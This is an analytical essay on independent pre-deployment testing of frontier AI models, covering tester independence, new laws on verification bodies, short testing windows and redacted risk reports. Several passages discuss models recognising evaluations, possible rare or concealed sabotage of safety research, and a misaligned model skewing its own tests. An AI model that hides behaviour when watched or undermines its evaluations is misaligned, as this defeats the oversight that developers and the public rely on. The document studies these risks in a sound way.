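Gyges argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. In his September pledge, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges replies that those supervisors work for the government and a bank can't opt out of them. Even a public-spirited tester has a reason to protect its access and save its objections for the worst cases, because the next model could be more dangerous. A reader commenting on Gabriel Alfour's *Why AI Evaluation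 Regimes are bad* defends evaluators against other charges but considers the fear of losing access a much better criticism.

Even guaranteed access would not ensure that a tester's objection was well founded. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that outsiders' access to AI companies produces useful results. Kalkar and colleagues' partial solution is to let a verifier formally conclude that the evidence was insufficient. A company could then no longer pass by withholding information, and a tester's complaint that three days were too few would become an official result.

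Social ties probably influence testers more subtly than the other three. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Few people would hide a dangerous finding to please a friend, but a friend's explanation sounds more reasonable than a stranger's, so a tester might settle for a small change when they ought to recommend a delay. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology that evaluators and company staff often think alike about AI risk. If so, they may overlook the same dangers.

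Existing conflict-of-interest rules miss some of this. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complains that the evaluators' standard AEF-1 overlooks recent employment and pending job offers, and cannot stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary while he is still assessing the company. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing, which would address the job offer but not the friendships.

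### A pooled fund and an assigned verifier

Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the selection and payment of IVOs out of the developer's control. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund. An administrator independent of both companies and IVOs would invite bids for each assessment, and each bid would set out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed. A company could challenge the administrator's choice by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick the IVO.

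The IVO would receive its fee as it completed agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. If the company refused to supply information, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. A separate oversight body would designate IVOs and could withdraw the designation. It would also receive the full report, including the confidential parts, so the company could not keep an adverse finding to itself. The company would have to document its corrections or its reasons for disagreeing, and unresolved problems would stay on the record.

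Brundage and colleagues would leave more of the current market in place. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

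Neither proposal gives the tester a veto. Kalkar and colleagues call IVO findings "evidence, not verdicts" and let regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide how to respond. They would also limit each finding to a particular version of a system in a defined use. An IVO could therefore more easily find a model unfit to screen job applicants than conclude that a general-purpose model should not launch at all.

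### What a verifier must do about an unacceptable risk

California's SB 813, which the governor approved on September 9, 2026, licenses assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), but requires nobody to use them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, provided the amount doesn't depend on the result. The act does not require an IVO that finds an unacceptable risk to tell anyone. An IVO's annual report to the state covers its methods, governance and funding, but not its findings.

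An earlier version of the bill was much stronger. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that this version would have let private bodies certify models and decertify those that fell short. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Decertification would have removed that advantage, giving the company a financial reason to act on the finding even though it could still release the model. The legislature dropped both parts.

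Connecticut's law of May 2026 offers a milder version of the same incentive. It created a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against state standards. Companies take part voluntarily. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies whose systems pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, but they do not mention any duty for an IVO to report a dangerous system or any power to delay its release.

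*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in early July 2026, as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer chooses the auditor, who must not have a financial interest in the developer. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

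The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework. A company could pass while releasing a model that the auditor considers too dangerous, if the framework allows it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions no power to delay a release.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act goes furthest. It was introduced on July 23, 2026 and is listed as pending in a House committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It would cover developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO within a year of the first suitable licence (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected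 benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company normally makes that judgement now.

The IVO would report at least every six months, to the company and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the company could not edit the report first. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would make the recommended corrections, and the IVO would then give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. If new information overturned an earlier favourable assessment, the IVO would have to say so within seven days, and the company would have another seven to answer.

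The company would have to respond, but it could release the model in the meantime. The bill would impose a fine for failing to answer, but not for giving an answer that the IVO considers inadequate. Later regulations could, however, make some corrections compulsory.

Only an imminent catastrophic risk would trigger a stronger response. The IVO would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The company could seek an expedited hearing. If an IVO found a serious biological-weapons flaw on a Tuesday, two days before launch, and referred it that evening, the Secretary could stop the launch on Wednesday. But if the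 IVO took the full 72 hours, it would refer the flaw on Friday, the day after the release.

The FRONTIER Act would let the developer choose among licensed IVOs, and it has no rule against replacing a strict one. It does give IVOs a reason to object, because an IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct, so victims could not sue an IVO that was merely careless.

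The bill would also stop states from imposing new audit or independent verification requirements on developers, and Trahan's office names the Illinois law among the bill's targets. Congress could replace the Illinois audit before it begins.

### The White House Accord and Amodei's proposals

Companies will have outside auditors sooner under the White House Accord of September 2026 than under any of these laws. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will pick their auditors before those standards exist. The commitments are voluntary, and Reuters mentions no duty on auditors to tell the government about a dangerous model and no effect of the audits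 on a release. Kalkar and colleagues fear that this kind of self-regulation will devalue independent verification.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An evaluator's warning could presumably lead the government to block training, and the wait would leave time to hear an objection. But the wait would not necessarily delay a sale to customers, because it applies to using the model to build the next one.

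These ideas look stronger than the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Kalkar and colleagues say the draft would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

| Measure | Timing | Must developers undergo assessment? | Can an adverse finding stop a release? |
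|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Criteria for IVOs due by January 1, 2028 | No, it only licenses assessors | No |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted May 2026 | No, participation is voluntary | No such power reported |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 1, 2028 | Yes, every year | No such power reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Not enacted | Yes, for the largest developers | Only if the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |
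| White House Accord | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Promised, but not required by law | No such power reported |
| Amodei's proposals | Not enacted | Yes | Possibly, if the government blocks training |

### Scarce experts, immature standards and captured regulators

The practical objection is that too few people can do the work. Kalkar and colleagues concede that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. Gyges treats METR's size, about 35 employees, as another reason it can't check a company that employs thousands. If a licensing body excluded everyone with close friends at a leading developer, the remaining testers might miss a flaw that a better-connected expert would have found. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO bring in specialists as subcontractors, but they would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules.

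The reader who commented on Alfour's essay notes that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee, and thinks critics should point to specific bad decisions instead of connections between people. That standard is fair to the individuals, but outsiders rarely learn about the most worrying kind of decision, which is a tester's choice not to object.

Immature standards are a more serious problem. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out major deception by the company only at the highest level. A government licence might therefore give official approval to tests that aren't reliable enough to justify it. The Foundation for American Innovation sees an advantage in licensing verifiers, because Congress would not have to write technical standards into law while the technology is changing. The FRONTIER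 Act would also let the government revoke an IVO's licence once its methods became obsolete. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in requirements as the science improves. That seems sensible, but early verifiers would often have to report that they could not tell whether a model was safe.

Companies or politicians could also capture the licensing body. California's agency must include engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that help develop its criteria. It needs their knowledge, but they have an interest in criteria that their employers can easily meet. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that the companies selling AI already play a leading part in designing and promoting its evaluations. A government that wanted a model released could threaten the licence of an IVO that objected. Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work so that no single institution sets the rules, applies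 them and polices itself. This would make capture harder but requires several bodies that do not yet exist.

Letting developers choose their own IVO could also make the system too slow. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a model about every two months, and choosing an IVO from competing bids and settling a dispute over access could easily take longer than that. It would be more practical to assign each developer an IVO for a fixed term and let only the licensing body remove it. The IVO would then already know the developer's systems when a launch approached. A legislature would still have to decide whether the developer must wait for the IVO's conclusion, and for how long.

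## Is the testing time too short to support an objection?

How long a developer should wait for an outside tester depends on what the tester has found. A tester who breaks a model's safeguards on the first day can object that same day. Most of the argument about testing time concerns testers who have found nothing and object because they didn't get to run all their experiments.

### The complaint of April 2025

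The complaint became widely known through the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). According to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), eight people told the newspaper that they had "just days" to evaluate new OpenAI models, instead of the usual several months. The eight were either OpenAI staff or outside testers, so the complaint was partly about the company's own testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testing took six months for GPT-4 but was cut to days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper's sources thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

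City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relayed one tester's view that this was "reckless" and that OpenAI should be getting more cautious. Other complaints were more specific. Testers had found some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months. OpenAI had also promised to fine-tune models, which means training them further on specialised data, to test how much they could help a determined attacker. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee objected to OpenAI testing checkpoints that it then developed further.

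OpenAI replied that those checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no agreed standard requires fine-tuning tests, and that the company follows best practice and documents what it does.

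The contrast between six months and a few days probably exaggerates the difference, because it seems to compare the whole testing programme for GPT-4 with the time particular testers had for o3. METR had about three weeks for o3. Still, if testers needed two months to notice something important in GPT-4, a much weaker model, a tester with five days has good reason to worry about what they missed.

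The complaint has since spread beyond OpenAI. In July 2026 Axios reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the number of requests they can send through it is limited. They reach the limit quickly, so they can't test for all of the time they are given.

### The documented windows

Developers and evaluators have published the lengths of only some testing windows. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research, which miclchen spot-checked and corrected. Miclchen advises readers who need verified information to go to the original documents.

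Most of the table below relies on that list. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and the GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Apollo Research's own account. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the source for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Documented window |
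|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Individual experts | Recruitment began about seven months before launch; length of access not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | External testing groups | "A number of weeks" with a February checkpoint, so probably not all before launch |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About two and a half months before launch, and several weeks after it |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | Six days |
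| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | Seven days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks according to METR, 15 days according to OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | Eight days |
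| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
| GPT-6 Astra | After June 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

The testing windows in the table are usually short, but they have not steadily shrunk. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. AISI's windows for Anthropic's models went from under a week to eight days and then to three working days. The rows are hard to compare because a large team can do more in a week than two people can in a month. Many tests are missing from the table because nobody has said how long they took. If companies are more willing to publish long windows than short ones,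 typical windows are shorter than the table suggests.

Testers can also have less time before launch than the length of the testing period suggests. Red-teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI launched it on May 13. Findings from the last six weeks could improve the product but not delay the launch. By contrast, METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, early enough to send its interim report six days before the launch.

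### Why Apollo Research declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Anthropic launched the model on February 5, twelve days after Apollo first got access.

Anthropic published a summary that Apollo had co-written and endorsed. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore doubted that it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected those experiments to take significant time and decided to give no formal assessment "at this stage". According to the summary, the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

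Apollo declined, so nobody could honestly count its work in the model's favour. Anthropic deserves some credit for printing this in its own document and stating plainly that the engagement "did not yield conclusive results".

Apollo said it needed more time to reach a view. That is a reason to delay the release, but the summary includes no request for Anthropic to wait. Apollo's refusal to give a view is good evidence that the testing window was too short for its purpose, but it isn't evidence either way about whether the model was dangerous.

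AISI tested the same model in three working days and did report results. It looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its two predecessors. This seems to conflict with what Apollo saw, though the two ran different tests. Opus 4.6 was still better than its predecessors at recognising tests. When AISI asked the models directly which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, against 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5.

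AISI acknowledged that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that the model might sabotage research only very rarely or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. Much the same worries led Apollo to decline. Either response is defensible. AISI's gives readers some data but can mislead those who skip the limitations, a risk Apollo avoided by declining.

More days would not necessarily have been enough for Apollo. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models' awareness of being tested increasingly affects black-box evaluations, in which a tester sees only what the model writes. The alternative, white-box access, lets a tester examine the model's internal workings. A tester with twenty days and only a chat window might spend most of that time collecting more results of the kind Apollo considered largely uninformative.

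### The European yardstick of 20 business days

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a published standard that gives a figure for adequate testing time. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

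The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company that signs the Code to give its evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. How much time is enough depends on the risk and the method, including how new the method is. The Code gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and most methods. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, has a similar figure for substantially novel systems.

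Twenty business days is four weeks. Since the start of 2025, only METR's testing window for GPT-5 has come close to that. METR's work took three weeks, but if it kept its access from July 10 until the launch on August 7, it had almost exactly 20 business days.

The Code entitles independent outside evaluators to adequate time too, but a company doesn't have to use them in two cases. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model whose risks were acceptable and whose workings the company knows well. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

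A company may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it looked for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. To qualify, evaluators need relevant expertise and good security.

The first exception would be hard to use for a typical flagship model, since companies release those because they are more capable. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% and its predecessor 37.6%. But AISI's three days would not by themselves prove a breach of the Code, because the 20 days are an example, not a fixed minimum, and the Code lets a company reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. A tester given three days can still cite the 20-day figure and ask the company to justify allowing so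 much less time, without having to prove that 17 more days would have revealed a flaw.

### What a clean result can show

A calculation shows how much a few extra days of testing can matter. Suppose a tester sends a model 50 requests a day for help with something dangerous, and the model refuses every time. Assume that each request has the same independent probability, *p*, that the model complies.

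If the model's failure rate is *p*, the chance that it refuses all *n* requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it does refuse them all, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The borderline value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In three days the tester can run 150 trials, and if the model refuses every time, its failure rate is probably below 2%. In twenty days the tester can run 1,000 trials, which lowers the limit to 0.3%.

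If the company considers anything above 0.5% unacceptable, the tester with three days can't show that the model is good enough, even if it is flawless. They would need 600 clean trials, which take 12 days.

The same arithmetic gives the chance of catching a real flaw.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing at least one failure in three days | Chance in twenty days |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
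| 0.5% | 53% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 63% |

Three days is enough time to find a common failure. But testers have only a slightly better than even chance of finding a failure that occurs once in every 200 attempts, and one that rare could still happen many times a day in a very popular product. Of two equally skilled testers, one may therefore have evidence to show the company while the other has none, purely because of luck.

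### Why real testing is harder than this

The calculation assumes that the tester can work at full speed from the start. In practice, testers have to connect their software to the model, find out why some tests crash and check whether apparent refusals are real. If this takes two days, a three-day window leaves 50 trials and a limit of 6%, while a four-week window is barely affected.

New kinds of test take much longer to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A longer testing window would not cover that cost. But evaluators could do much of this work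 before the model arrives if someone funded it and told them roughly what to expect.

Checkpoints also change during testing. Apollo received a second version of Claude Opus 4.6 two days after the first and could not simply combine the two sets of results. AISI avoided part of this problem by later confirming that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. That check also takes time, and testers have to do it at the end, when they have the least time left.

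The trials are rarely independent, either. Suppose the 150 requests are 15 scenarios with ten wordings each, and the model treats every wording of a scenario alike. The tester then effectively has 15 trials and can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 18%. The average failure rate is even less meaningful against attackers, who search for an approach that works and then use it every time.

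No number of trials can correct for test awareness, since the 3/*n* limit applies only to how the model behaves in tests.

### Why three days can be enough

Other facts favour the developers. Automated tests run far faster than 50 trials a day. Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 4.6 made around 100,000 queries to the model. If each query were an independent trial and none showed a failure, the limit would be 0.003%. But the queries came from only about 750 starting instructions, and if each of those counts as one trial, the limit is 0.4%. The right figure for any particular behaviour lies between the two, and Anthropic says an audit of this size is bound to miss some very rare failures.

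OpenAI reports that its automated searches for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip. Ten thousand chips could do in three days what would take one chip 80 years. Heidecke's defence of faster testing is therefore serious, at least for attacks that a machine can generate and score. But it justifies OpenAI's own testing better than it justifies the time OpenAI gives outsiders, who may be sharing one slow connection.

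Automation also carries a risk when staff are in a hurry. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. The company thought the danger was small in this case, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, and that busy teams might accept code they don't fully understand. An outside tester with three days would also be tempted to accept such code.

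Earlier work also makes testing faster. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe how AISI used one set of simulated scenarios to test four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, for sabotage of safety research. AISI later tested Opus 4.6 for the same behaviour and compared it with two of those four models. The earlier work probably explains how AISI could finish the later test in three working days, since an experienced evaluator with a ready-made test mainly needs time to run it and read the results. However, a ready-made test covers dangers that somebody has already thought of, and newer models seem to be getting better at recognising such tests.

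Some serious flaws also turn up quickly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI found an attack pattern that defeated GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not verify the final configuration. Six hours were enough to support an objection, but nobody could withdraw it with much confidence until AISI had tested the safeguards again. A schedule that ends on the day the tester reports leaves no time for that retest.

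A staged launch is one way to give testers more time without keeping the model from everyone. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on June 26, 2026 and continued to test its safeguards during this preview. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on a launch candidate with the biological content filters switched off. If the preview had revealed a serious problem, OpenAI could still have delayed wider access. A staged launch wouldn't help with risks that arise inside the company or among the first users.

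### Measuring what extra time finds

Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer needs staff to oversee an outside evaluation, and that a long one can interfere with the release schedule. But they also argue that more time reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, because evaluators can rerun a surprising test before they report it. METR's corrected estimate for GPT-5.4 is an example of why such checks matter. A developer that fears mistaken objections therefore has a reason to give testers more time.

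Nobody seems to have shown how many serious flaws an extra week of testing would catch. Researchers could study this by comparing releases. For each model, they would record how long outsiders had it, how many people worked on it, and which serious flaws they reported before launch. They would then count the serious flaws that anyone found in the first three months after launch, excluding any that outside testers could not have found with the access they had. If models with shorter testing times consistently had more of these flaws, the testers' complaint would have much stronger support.

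The comparison would need care because a cautious company may allow more time for the models that worry it most, and those models could have more flaws both before and after launch. A popular model also has more people looking for its flaws. Outsiders rarely learn how many flaws testers found before launch, so the developers would have to supply those counts.

It would be simpler to check when testers find flaws within each test. OpenAI could add dates to its red-teamers' flaw logs and publish only the number of serious findings per day of testing, without helping attackers. If that number fell to almost nothing after the first week, it would suggest that 20 business days is more than most tests need. The window was too short if testers were still finding serious flaws on the last day.

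In a small experiment, a developer could give the same checkpoint to two equally skilled teams, ask one for its launch recommendation after three days and the other after twenty, and see how often the recommendations differed. A fourth week of testing might justify a delay if it regularly changed "no objection" to "do not release", but not if it only uncovered minor bugs.

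## Does confidentiality keep adverse findings from the public?

A tester who finds a problem may still need the developer's permission to show anyone the evidence. Developers say they review reports to protect secrets and hazardous details, and that they don't block criticism. Checking this requires reading both the full and published versions. Outsiders rarely can, but Anthropic has several times let METR read both versions of the company's own risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low.

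### Redactions that hid little

In its summer 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and accurately labelled.

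METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, used the same four criteria. METR asked what sort of text Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether each cut fairly balanced the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency, and whether the missing text was material to any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic. The last criterion is the most likely to expose a company that hides criticism, because such a company would remove the passages that support its critics.

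Anthropic had removed five passages, labeling four as intellectual property and one as a public safety matter. METR had minor objections to two of these labels, because one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and the safety redaction was partly about operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

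METR was still able to publish its criticism that Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a small staff survey, which METR didn't trust to catch worrying new abilities. METR also disclosed methodological problems, which it had learned about in private, in Anthropic's experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. The problems had probably made the model look more capable than it was, which was mildly reassuring, but they also made METR slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. A company using confidentiality to protect its reputation would have wanted this embarrassing disclosure removed.

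Criticism can also disappear without any redaction, as happened in the same review. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some of the answers led METR to downgrade or withdraw a complaint. METR marked each case where this happened. In one, METR had objected that Anthropic hadn't adequately analysed why the new model refused less often to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR dropped the objection, but the explanation isn't in the risk report. Reviewers should change their minds when they get better information, but when that information stays private, readers have to trust that it was good.

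In May 2026, METR published an adverse review of the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February risk report. The reviewers did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). They thought the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions this time. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the section relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey results that the public could not see. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave them out. Counting redactions would not have revealed these omissions, since a company doesn't need to redact evidence it never put in the report.

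OpenAI's cuts to METR's evaluation of GPT-5 also look fairly harmless. Sato listed them as details of an "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about the interim report that METR sent before the launch. None of these affected METR's conclusions about the model. However, to know whether anyone objected to a launch, the public would need to know what the tester told the company beforehand.

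Companies can also influence the wording of a text without redacting it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the result. Readers see only the agreed version, so they can't tell which words came from Anthropic.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Confidentiality kept far more from readers of METR's report of November 5, 2026, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

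*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If each model helps to build the next one, anyone who wants to object to a model may have less and less time to examine it first.

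METR was free to publish these conclusions, but not most of its best evidence. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the table and remarks in the text together covered every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but not what METR learned from it.

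One missing part is the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). By Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is probably the most alarming conclusion in the report, and readers have to judge it without seeing the analysis.

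The best quantitative evidence that is still public is a trend in benchmark scores. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
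| The same analysis with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, which also uses private evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

Anthropic made about 13 months' worth of progress in the year to October 2026 if the rate was 1.1, and nearly three years' worth if it was 2.9. METR thought most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well, so a sceptic who has only the public evidence can reasonably believe that little has changed. The rest of the evidence METR could publish is weaker. For instance, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

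Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their change of mind after seeing the private data gives readers a reason to trust METR, but no way to check its work. Mowshowitz also thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it could print. METR itself is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Someone who read the missing passages might become more worried, or just more confused. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

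### A public estimate and a private one

METR also found that what Anthropic said publicly about how much AI had sped up its research differed from what it wrote privately. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

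Anthropic was less sure in the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

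The public statement was defensible. If models are improving at twice the old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone explains a speed-up of about 1.8 times. But someone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was fairly confident that this figure was below two. The company left out its own doubt, which made the statement more reassuring than what it believed.

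The doubt mattered because METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

This difference is the best evidence against the developers' assurance, yet Anthropic let METR make it public. Anthropic could have redacted anything non-public, and a company determined to hide criticism would have redacted this first. Anthropic seems to tolerate criticism of its conclusions while withholding much of the data others would need to test them.

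### Anthropic's reasons and Parliament's request

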